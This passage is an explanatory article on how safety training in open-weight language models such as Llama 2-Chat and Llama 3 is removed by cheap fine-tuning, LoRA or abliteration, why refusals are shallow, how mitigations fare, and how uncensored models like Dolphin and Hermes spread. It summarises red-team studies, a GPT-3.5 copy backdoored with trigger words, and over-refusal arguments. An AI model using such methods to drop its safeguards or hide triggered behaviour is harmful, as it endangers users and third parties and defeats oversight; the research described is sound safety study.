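# Removal of safety training from open-weight language models and the spread of modified copies

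## What safety training does and how a published model can be changed

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Well-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before publishing such a model, the developer usually trains it to decline harmful requests, such as those for help building a weapon or writing malware. The results of that training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the weights can train them further or edit them directly. A copy downloaded a month after release may therefore lack a safeguard that worked on release day. How reliable such a safeguard is depends on how the training changed the model.

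### Weights, pretraining and safety training

A language model is a long series of calculations that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers these calculations use. Small models have a few hundred million weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. Weights are stored as files on a disk whatever the model's size, and copying the model means copying those files.

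Pretraining gives the weights their values. The developer starts from random numbers, runs a vast quantity of text through the model, and after each batch nudges the weights so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. A model can only get good at this across textbooks, code and web forums by picking up a lot of chemistry, programming and forum manners along the way. Nothing in the procedure marks some of that knowledge as off limits. (Developers can filter the text beforehand, which is a different kind of safeguard.)

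After pretraining, a model continues the text it is given, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests paired with good responses. For a harmful request, the good response is a refusal. Much as in pretraining, developers adjust the weights to make the example response more probable.

Training by preference comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r, chosen so that the scores predict the picks:

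P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of winning, and if A's score is two points higher, A wins about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the separate reward model's score r with a quantity computed from the language model itself. This quantity is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability at the start of this training stage, multiplied by a constant. If the people comparing responses prefer refusals to harmful answers, both methods make refusals more likely.

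### Unwilling or unable

Safety training could in principle make a model refuse harmful requests while its weights still hold what it would need to answer them, or it could make the model unable to answer them well even if it stopped refusing. The two models could score exactly the same on a list of harmful requests. To tell them apart, one has to remove the refusals and look at the quality of the answers.

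Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and does not directly train it to lose the knowledge needed to answer them. Developers also penalize the model for straying too far from its original version so that it keeps its skills, which helps preserve that knowledge too. Much of the knowledge also has legitimate uses. A model that can help a pharmacology student with drug interactions knows much of what a poisoner would ask about, and erasing that knowledge would make the model less useful to the student.

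A person can restore an answer that the model merely withholds without knowing the subject, because the model already contains the content. Adding knowledge that the model never had is also possible, but someone must first find the material and then train the model on it or supply it with the request.

### What a developer can still do after release

Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and get text back, but they don't get the weights. The developer can read the traffic, filter it, retrain the model after a failure, close an account, or withdraw the model altogether. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) mentions that export controls briefly cut off overseas access to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, in the summer of 2026. Such a ban can work because users reach Fable 5 through a service that can be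 switched off.

A developer cannot remotely shut off a model that someone has downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but the old files will still work. Deleting the download page does not remove existing copies, including any that other people have uploaded elsewhere. A licence may forbid certain uses, but enforcing it requires finding the person in breach, who may be running the model on a machine with no internet connection. Filters that run beside the model, known as system-level safeguards, protect only the services whose operators choose to run them.

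A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would otherwise decline. It doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts with the safety training intact, and the operator of a hosted model can watch for the wording and train against it. Jailbreaks are also decent evidence that safety training makes a model unwilling to answer rather than unable, at least when the answer is correct, because rewording a request gives the model little or no new information. A change to the weights applies to every later conversation without any special wording, and one person can make the change for everyone who downloads the modified model.

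### Four ways to change a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use it to teach a model to write discharge letters in the hospital's style. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which its maker can publish as a separate, much smaller file.

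Weight editing changes selected weights directly, without a training run. The most important kind for refusals is abliteration, which prevents the model from producing the refusal direction, a pattern in its internal activations on which refusing largely depends.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. People merge models hoping to combine, for example, one model's skill at mathematics with another's skill at writing prose.

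Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on smaller hardware. The person doing it normally wants the model to behave the same, but rounding changes billions of weights, so whether the model still refuses the same requests needs to be tested.

A derivative model is one made by changing, combining or compressing a published model. An uncensored model (the makers' own term) is a derivative whose maker deliberately removed the refusals.

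### How researchers score safety

Researchers usually test safety training by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how many it answers in part or in full. The share it answers is called the compliance rate, and a lower rate is better. The table gives invented figures for a published model and a modified copy, both tested on the same list of 100 requests.

| Response | Published model | Modified copy |
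|---|---|---|
| Declines | 94 | 3 |
| Declines in its opening words, then answers anyway | 3 | 2 |
| Answers in part | 2 | 15 |
| Answers in full | 1 | 80 |
| **Compliance rate** | **6%** | **97%** |

The second row shows why the grading method matters. The simplest grader is a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal. It would count that row as refusals and report 3% and 95%. It would also count a page of gibberish as compliance, because gibberish contains none of those phrases. Many researchers use a second language model as the judge, with written criteria, and some have people read the responses. These methods classify some responses differently, so rates from two studies are directly comparable only if the studies used the same requests and the same grader. A list of requests for rude jokes will give a different rate from a list of requests about nerve agents.

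Chance also affects the measured rate. With only 100 requests, an observed 6% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 12%. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run can give a slightly different count. These effects are too small to explain a jump from 6% to 97%, but they are a reason for caution when ranking two models three points apart.

More importantly, the compliance rate does not measure whether the answers are any good. If a chemist read the modified copy's 80 full answers and found that half contained a mistake that would ruin the attempt, the rate would still be 97%. It would also stay the same if most of the remaining answers repeated what an ordinary web search turns up in ten minutes, although the danger would then seem much smaller. Researchers call the difference a model makes beyond other available sources its uplift. Far fewer studies measure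 uplift, because doing so takes subject experts and a comparison with search. The compliance rate is a good measure of lost refusals, but it gives only a rough upper limit on how many of the listed requests could have led to harm.

### The ordinary trade in modified models

Most people who modify open models aren't interested in refusals and want a model that, for example, writes better Portuguese or runs on a laptop. This can be seen on the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face and the largest public repository of machine learning models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site and drew family trees using the parent model that each uploader had listed. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives. Eighteen of them descend directly from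 Granite 3.1, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, but the tree runs to five generations. Other families run to nearly 40 generations.

The total overstates the number of language models because it also counts image generators, speech systems and classifiers. The model with the most direct derivatives in the census is an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. Many uploads are also little used: about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). The count of LoRA add-ons needs discounting too. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts their number on the site at hundreds of thousands, but found 958 for one very popular base, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, after excluding those that lacked licence information, had technical faults or were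 in unsuitable formats.

Downloads give a better idea of what people use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, about 2.2 billion downloads when each user is counted at most once per model per day. They also recorded how each of the most popular models was made. Quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads of these popular models in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before. Models made with LoRA and similar low-compute methods accounted for 8.8%, and merges for 1.3%. Laufer and colleagues likewise found that merges were much rarer than other derivatives. Longpre and colleagues also describe intermediaries that repackage other people's models to make them easier to use. Three of these groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. Many users therefore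 get their copy from someone other than the developer, for ordinary reasons such as ease of use.

The number of derivatives a model family has depends heavily on the counting rule. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, as Rai reports. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) applies a stricter rule. It tracks about 1,500 mainstream language models and excludes derivatives with five downloads or fewer, as well as copies merely repackaged to run on home computers. By that count, Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. Most new derivatives of mainstream models therefore start from one developer's decisions about safety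 training, whether or not the safeguards are later changed.

Uncensored models are a small share of derivatives, but none of these surveys counts them separately, and all of them rely on what uploaders declare. Laufer and colleagues could link a derivative to its parent only where the uploader had recorded the connection, and later generations are documented less fully. A derivative's page is on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derivatives have pages containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Licence terms can also be lost. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, with its restrictions on use, but when a Gemma derivative lists a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Someone who downloads a third-generation copy may be unable to learn from its page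 what the original developer trained the model to refuse, or whether the copy still refuses it.

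## Llama 2-Chat: how little fine-tuning it took to undo refusals

Much of the early evidence on how easily fine-tuning removes safety training comes from experiments on Llama 2-Chat, a family of open-weight chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights that Meta released in July 2023. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes three steps of safety training. The first two were the usual training on example responses and then RLHF, with a separate reward model for safety. In the third, Meta put an instruction to be safe at the start of prompts, collected the models' responses, and trained the models to respond that way without the instruction. By November 2023, researchers had published four papers in which they undid most of this safety training with fine-tuning.

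### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained the 7-billion-weight model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then sent it 330 other requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade each response for harm from 1 to 5. The share of responses graded 5, the most harmful, rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 50% after training on 10 examples and 80% after training on 50 or 100. These figures exclude responses graded 4, so the compliance rate may well have been higher.

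The same paper covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI ran on its own servers but let customers fine-tune for a fee. Fine-tuning it on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of its responses that received the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. Keeping the weights private did not protect the refusals once customers could train the model, though it meant OpenAI could still change the service. The researchers told the company about the problem before they published.

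Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight chat models from five organizations, using 100 examples and about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). The original models had answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful questions, and the modified ones answered between 98% and 99.5%. The questions concerned illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which the training examples covered, so the models had learned to answer harmful questions in general rather than memorizing a few replies. After training in English only, the 13-billion-weight Llama model answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The unmodified model had answered none in English and just under a fifth in each of the other two languages, so Meta's safety training had carried over to Chinese and French less completely than its removal did.

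Yang and colleagues also checked whether the modified models had become worse at ordinary work. On six general tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading, the average for the 13-billion-weight Llama model went from 55.8 to 55.1. Across all eight models the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.6. (The main tables of Qi and colleagues report harm only, so they leave this question open.)

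Larger models were no harder to modify. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, modified the largest version with one GPU for less than $200, including the cost of producing the training data. The original refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the modified copy refused 0.6%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 62% to 63%, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 82% to 83%. On a second list of 520 requests, the unmodified Llama 2-Chat models refused between 35% and 55% even when the team used a simple jailbreak, while the modified 70-billion-weight model refused about 1% without one.

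Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) examined the answers more closely in *BadLlama*. They modified the 13-billion-weight model, again for less than $200, and refusals on the list of 520, counted by searching for stock phrases, fell from 99% to 2%. A popular uncensored version made by hobbyists refused 13%. For the list of 783, the team hired three people to judge the responses without knowing which model had produced them. The three disagreed on only 3% of cases and found that the modified model followed 99.5% of instructions in most categories and 90% of those asking for hate speech. Another evaluator rated how useful each response was, and the average fell between "moderately" and "very" helpful. This rating is better evidence than a compliance rate, but it is one person's impression and doesn't show whether the advice would work. On eight general benchmarks, the modified model did slightly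 worse than the original on most and slightly better on one.

Gade and colleagues compared their costs with Meta's. At ordinary rental prices, the computing time to train the 13-billion-weight model would have cost about $553,000, more than 2,700 times as much as removing its refusals. Meta had also hired over 350 people for the first step of the safety training alone.

### Llama 3, a year later

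The cost fell further with Meta's next generation of models, Llama 3. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) describes removing their refusals with standard methods. This took 5 minutes and less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight version, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version. Newer methods cut the times to 1 minute and 30 minutes, respectively. The resulting add-on file can be smaller than 100 megabytes. Volkov did the work for Palisade Research, the safety organization behind much of the BadLlama work.

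The drop from $200 to a few dollars came mainly from more efficient software, and it isn't evidence that Llama 3's safety training was weaker than Llama 2's. The $200 was never the minimum, either. According to Volkov, the BadLlama team used about 18,000 examples and Lermen and colleagues used about 5,000, while Yang and colleagues got similar refusal rates with 100.

After standard fine-tuning, the smaller Llama 3 model attempted to answer 96% of chemical and biological requests, up from 4%. Volkov calls the effect on general skills minimal, which is fair for most of the tests but not all. The smaller model's score on school mathematics fell from 76% to 68% and the larger model's from 92% to 87%, while several other scores rose. Volkov used shortened versions of the benchmarks, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

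Copyright requests were the exception. The smaller model's success rate on requests to reproduce protected text fell from 27% to 17%, and the larger model's barely changed. In the other categories the grader accepts an attempt, but for copyright it requires the actual text, and a model that has not memorized a song cannot reproduce it even if it does not refuse.

### Refusals lost by accident

All of these researchers were trying to remove refusals, but Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both of their models on harmless public data, much as an ordinary customer would. They made a single pass through the data and, for Llama, used the officially recommended settings. Refusals weakened in every case. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues ran similar tests with narrower tasks and added Google's Gemma 1.1. The table gives the share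 of the 330 requests that drew a harmful response before and after training. The first three rows come from the 2023 paper and the last three from the 2024 paper.

| Harmless training data | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, first set | 0.3% → 16.1% | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 5.5% → 31.8% |
| General instructions, second set | 0.6% → 12.1% | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 4.5% → 23.9% |
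| Questions about images | 0% → 18.8% | not applicable |
| Summaries of dialogues | 1.5% → 23.4% | Gemma 1.1 7B: 1.8% → 2.0% |
| Database queries | 1.5% → 15.4% | Gemma 1.1 7B: 1.8% → 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% → 3.3% | Gemma 1.1 7B: 1.8% → 2.9% |

The damage is much smaller than after deliberate removal, and it isn't inevitable. Gemma hardly changed, and fine-tuning on mathematics did little harm to either model. But a customer has no obvious way to tell in advance whether fine-tuning will weaken a model's refusals. A company that fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat to summarize conversations would see its summary quality score rise from 25.5 to 51.7, and the test wouldn't show that the model now gave harmful responses to almost a quarter of harmful requests.

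Testing a few harmful requests might not reveal that fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. In the 2023 experiments, the effect varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. A school that fine-tuned a model as a tutor and then checked only that it still refused to discuss weapons could miss most of the change.

Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may forget its safety training as new examples overwrite it, or training only on helpful answers may tip the balance from refusing toward helping. A third possibility, at least for some public data sets, is that supposedly clean data contains harmful examples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, a 2024 study of models that accept images, found harmful samples in the training data of one such model, LLaVA. Retraining the model without those samples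 in the study only partly restored its safety, so harmful samples explain some of the loss, but harmless data also does damage.

### Why so few examples are enough

Because each token depends on those before it, the opening of a reply has a large influence on everything that follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety-trained model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with the start of an answer 1% of the time. After a refusal it still goes on to produce harmful content in 2% of cases, and after the start of an answer it does so in 90%. The chance of a harmful reply is

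0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

Now suppose that fine-tuning makes the model open with a refusal only 10% of the time, and changes nothing else:

0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

The model continues each opening exactly as it did before. It just starts in a different place.

Fine-tuning makes this kind of change quickly. For each token of an example answer, training computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. If the token that opens the answer has a probability of 0.01, its penalty is 4.6, while a later token with a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.1. Training pushes a token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is about ten times as strong for the opening token (0.99 against 0.10). The first few weight updates mostly change how the reply begins.

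Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples. After six updates, the share of harmful responses had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The training signal was strongest on the first few tokens of the response, and the probabilities of those tokens changed the most.

This only works if safety training mainly changed the opening words of a response, a condition the paper calls shallow safety alignment. One piece of evidence is that Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A more telling experiment used the pretrained model, which had received no safety training. On its own, it gave harmful responses to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers started its responses with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The model had already learned how to continue a refusal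 during pretraining, so safety training only needed to make it start one.

The researchers also compared the token probabilities of the chat model and the pretrained model at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57%. That is well short of 100%, so either safety training had some effect deeper in the reply or some continuations were too poor to count as harmful.

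Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. Example refusals written by people refuse from the start, so they don't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, the reward model scores the language model's own responses. Once the language model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful openings, so it gets little training in recovering from them.

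Qi and colleagues added such recoveries to the training, and the share of harmful continuations after five supplied tokens fell from 42% to 3%. The new model also lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

### The abilities underneath

A new opening is enough only because ordinary safety training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning affects a model's existing abilities in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small artificial models whose abilities they could specify exactly. In one case, they built a model that counts how often a certain letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the second count always differed from the first by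 a fixed amount, so the model could get the right result by counting as before and adding a constant.

The researchers call a thin addition of this kind a wrapper. In their experiments, fine-tuning rarely altered the ability under the wrapper, and they could restore the old behavior by removing a few weights or neurons, or with a little further training. They found supporting evidence in small language models trained on simple stories.

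Refusal in a 70-billion-weight model may not work like a constant added to a count, but the wrapper account fits the Llama results. If safety training had erased the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, 100 examples on other subjects could not have restored it. The wrapper account also implies that removing refusals from a more capable model exposes more capability. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, found this pattern in Llama 3, where larger models showed greater dangerous capabilities after removal.

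### Newer work on depth

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safety training is shallow mainly in how it affects the model's output, and less in what the model represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn at various points inside a harmful answer, and read the model's internal activations there. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly those activations separated harmful content from harmless. A model can therefore continue writing a harmful answer even when its activations strongly indicate that the answer is harmful.

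*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged version of preference training on three models and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. Models trained with the staged method also better resisted attacks that supply the first words of an answer. The suppression from standard preference training therefore still fades after the opening, but developers can improve on it. Resistance to a supplied opening differs from resistance to retraining, though, as the 2024 experiment with recoveries had shown.

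The fine-tuning figures above all come from models released in 2023 and 2024. None of these is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The argument about opening tokens may need changing for reasoning models, because they answer only after a long stretch of working that may already contain the grounds for a refusal. A few updates aimed at the first words of the answer might therefore not be enough to undo refusals. It is also possible that the first words of the working matter just as much.

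### Preventing accidental loss

One precaution is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's training data, which Qi and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo in their 2023 paper. Training on the first set of general instructions had raised the model's share of worst-grade responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. The share was 21.8% with 250 refusal examples in the mix, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. Mixing reversed less than half of the increase, and going from 500 to 1,000 examples didn't help. Qi and colleagues point out that the original safety training had used RLHF, and that imitating a few hundred refusals may be a poor substitute.

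Mixing in safety examples worked better against openly harmful data. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones lowered the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports 1.21% for a similar remedy on Llama 2-Chat 7B. The two studies used different models and mixtures, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

A second approach follows from the shallow-alignment explanation. In 2024 Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the original model. When they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on dialogue summaries, 3.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 23.4% without the restriction, and the summary score was nearly as good (50.1 against 51.7). The restriction lowered accuracy on mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. It held harmful responses to 4.6% even when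 the training data was openly harmful, which is strong evidence that most of the loss of safety occurs in the opening tokens.

A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can impose either measure on every customer. When someone downloads the weights and trains the model themselves, they decide whether to use the measures. The measures can therefore help a careful hospital or school, but they don't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, concluded in a policy brief that none of the available mitigations was guaranteed to work.

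Customers can also test the model again after fine-tuning, which should catch much of the accidental loss of safety if the test covers enough kinds of request. Testing is less reliable when someone else has modified the model. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave safely unless a request contained certain trigger words. On the standard test, it gave worst-grade responses to 4.2% of requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the trigger words were added, the rate was 63.3%.

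## WizardLM, Dolphin and the makers of uncensored models

Hobbyists were publishing chat models without refusals several months before researchers wrote up their experiments on Llama 2-Chat. Many open chat models of early 2023 were small projects that took a pretrained model, such as Meta's first LLaMA, and taught it to follow instructions using a published set of examples. This made the hobbyists' job easier in one respect, because they could make an uncensored version by removing the refusals from the examples and repeating the training.

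### Leaving the refusals out

The refusals in WizardLM and Vicuna, two popular models, came from ChatGPT. Both models were trained on large collections of questions that ChatGPT had answered. When ChatGPT declined a request, its refusal became part of the training data, and the new model learned to refuse as well. Eric Hartford's essay *Uncensored Models* (2023) gives an example from the WizardLM data, a puzzle about a spy who wants to hide the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotes about success. In the recorded answer, ChatGPT declines to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage".

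Hartford, a software engineer, wasn't the first to remove such answers. An anonymous account on Hugging Face had posted an "unfiltered" version of the Vicuna data by April 12, 2023. The Hugging Face page for a model trained on a version from early May, *vicuna-13b-free*, included a warning that some censorship might remain. In *sharegpt dataset*, a hobbyist called winglian asked for an official Vicuna with fewer "as an AI model" replies. Hartford adapted the Vicuna group's filtering script to WizardLM's data and published several uncensored models that May. *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*, a New York Times article by Thompson (2023), reports that he had taken up the project after Microsoft laid him off and that ChatGPT's refusals had frustrated him.

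A model made this way never learned to refuse from its instruction data, whereas Llama 2-Chat had learned to refuse before researchers trained it to stop. Hartford therefore needed no harmful examples, but he had to repeat all of the instruction training, which took about 26 hours on four GPUs for the smallest model. Volkov removed refusals from Llama 3 far more quickly because that model had already been trained to chat. Filtering also requires access to the training examples, and Meta did not publish the ones it used for Llama 2-Chat's safety training.

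Even a model that wasn't trained to refuse in this way sometimes refuses. When the Times tested Hartford's WizardLM, it declined a few prompts, including one about building a bomb, but it described ways of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. The filter may have missed some refusals, or the model may have learned to refuse in pretraining, since ordinary text also contains people declining requests. The pretrained Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues tested didn't comply with every harmful request either. Hartford seems to accept this limitation. Featherless AI's *WizardLM 7B V1.0 Uncensored*, a summary of one of his models, acknowledges that no model can be "truly uncensored".

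### Dolphin becomes a product

Hartford (2023) announced a larger project in *Dolphin* on July 2, 2023. Microsoft researchers had described Orca, a model trained on GPT-4's explanations, but Hartford doubted that the company would release the data. So he and a group of volunteers built their own version of the dataset, with about 1 million GPT-4 answers and 3.5 million GPT-3.5 answers. They filtered out "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias" and planned to train models of several sizes on what remained.

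The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz soon gave the project a grant that paid for its computing, Hartford told 404 Media (*Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*). The firm took no stake and, by his account, had no control over the work.

Two years later, Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a Dolphin model called Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, which is based on a model by the French company Mistral. According to its Hugging Face page, *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, the goal was to make the "most uncensored" version of the Mistral model, and the result became the default for all Venice users.

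Unlike with Hartford's first models, the makers appear to have removed refusals from this Dolphin model. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for hosted models, describes it as a fine-tuned version of Mistral's instruction-trained model. Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues at 10a Labs (2026) report in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that the makers used both fine-tuning and orthogonalization, the kind of weight editing used in abliteration. But a copy of the model on Hugging Face lists Mistral's pretrained model as its base, so the evidence isn't quite consistent.

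Another notice, OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025), advertises a refusal rate of 2.2% for the Venice Edition, against 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are promotional, and a test on which Claude refuses 71% of requests presumably consists mostly of requests that mainstream models are meant to decline. It is therefore weak evidence of how often those models refuse ordinary requests.

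Dolphin is popular with people who build software on uncensored models. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Dolphin was the model in 499 of them, or 30%. The company attributes this mainly to Dolphin being readily available in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Seventy-seven GitHub projects, some of which may be among the 499, use Venice's service or its Dolphin model. They include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Venice sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

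### Hermes and the role-players

The AI company Nous Research makes the Hermes models, which have a broader aim. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, 2024) calls Hermes 3 "neutrally-aligned", meaning its training encourages it to follow instructions exactly, whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. Those instructions include the system prompt, a standing text in which whoever runs the model sets its character and rules. A school could in principle tell Hermes to avoid certain subjects, and a novelist could tell it to play a murderer.

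Hartford thanked Teknium, among others, for help with Dolphin, but Hermes has since moved beyond hobbyist methods. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes about 5 million training examples, most of which teach the model to reason step by step. Training the largest version took 71,616 GPU hours, compared with roughly 100 for Hartford's smallest WizardLM, a far smaller model trained on older hardware.

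Hermes also refuses more often than its marketing might suggest. Nous built a test called RefusalBench from requests that other models commonly decline, and Hermes 4 70B answered 59.5% of them, according to a model description hosted by FriendliAI. The same description lists a later Hermes as the best scorer among "non-abliterated" models, so Nous distinguishes its approach from editing refusals out. Hermes doesn't fit neatly into the category of uncensored models, because reducing refusals is only one of many aims of its training.

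People who use chatbots for role-play have another reason to avoid refusals, because a refusal breaks character. Jerry Meng, who founded the companion app Kindroid, said in an article reposted by Low (2024) that he starts from a model without guardrails so that users can shape a companion's personality freely. He wanted it to suit both a New York artist and someone from the deep South.

A model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily good at role-play. Hugging Face's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describes a version of Dolphin that went through two more stages of pretraining and light fine-tuning to become a role-play model. 10a Labs found that Venice charges $0.50 per million input tokens for its role-play model and $0.20 for its general one, so some customers are apparently willing to pay more for role-play.

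### Whose computer is it?

The best-known argument for uncensored models is about ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes, and he compares a model to his toaster, his car and his knife. Quixi AI, the group he founded, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values. The Venice Edition's page has a more businesslike version of the argument, which is that a company renting a hosted model gives up control of the model and of its own data, and has to accept the same rules as every other customer. These complaints are reasonable, but any open-weight model solves most of them, and only the one about rules has much to do with refusals.

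The obvious objection is that a model can affect people other than its owner. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford published a list of objections that he had asked GPT-4 to write because he found his human opponents too shrill. One is that AI, unlike a toaster, can have far-reaching effects on society and needs some form of accountability. He also asked GPT-4 for a counter-reply, which was that society lets people drive and punishes those who break the rules. But drivers need licences and cars have number plates, and there is no equivalent of either for a model running on a private computer.

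Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Thompson that concern about these chatbots was "completely legitimate". He was less sure about the remedy, and asked what would be appropriate in a society that values free speech. Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of the volunteer project Open Assistant, put the responsibility on the platforms that spread harmful material, arguing that 10,000 fake news articles on his hard drive would hurt no one. His argument works well for propaganda, which needs an audience, but not for responses that someone acts on in private, when the person at risk may be the user. When 404 Media asked an early Dolphin model about suicide, it gave a warning and a hotline number, but described methods after the reporter insisted.

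Hartford also told Thompson that nobody could stop uncensored models, any more than anyone could have stopped the printing press. The low cost of removing refusals from Llama 2-Chat supports his claim. But most people will not retrain a model themselves, even for a few dollars, and convenience seems to explain much of Dolphin's success on GitHub. Publishing a ready-made copy can therefore increase use even if someone else could have made it.

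### Refusals that get in the way

Hartford cites fiction, erotic role-play and curiosity as legitimate uses of uncensored models. He argues that a novel may contain rape and murder, and that wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one. The spy puzzle shows that at least some refusals in the training data were silly. A post about the uncensored Llama 2, summarized by Plushcap, makes the same point with a recipe for spicy mayo. Andreas Köpf, who led the Open Assistant team, told Thompson that its safety system blocked some legitimate questions in early tests.

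These examples, from 2023 models, show that over-refusal happened but not how often. They also don't show that removing every refusal is the right fix. A developer could delete the answer to the spy puzzle from the training data and keep the refusals about bombs, but Hartford's filter was much less selective.

Medicine and security work make the choice harder, because the model usually can't check who is asking. A rule strict enough to stop a poisoner will sometimes stop a nurse. Removing the rule helps both, but it doesn't make the answer correct. When the Times asked Open Assistant about a lump on someone's neck, it replied that further biopsies might be needed. The advice was plausible, but it wasn't based on an examination. One objection GPT-4 generated was that a compliant model may still be inaccurate or misleading.

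### Alignment as a separate layer

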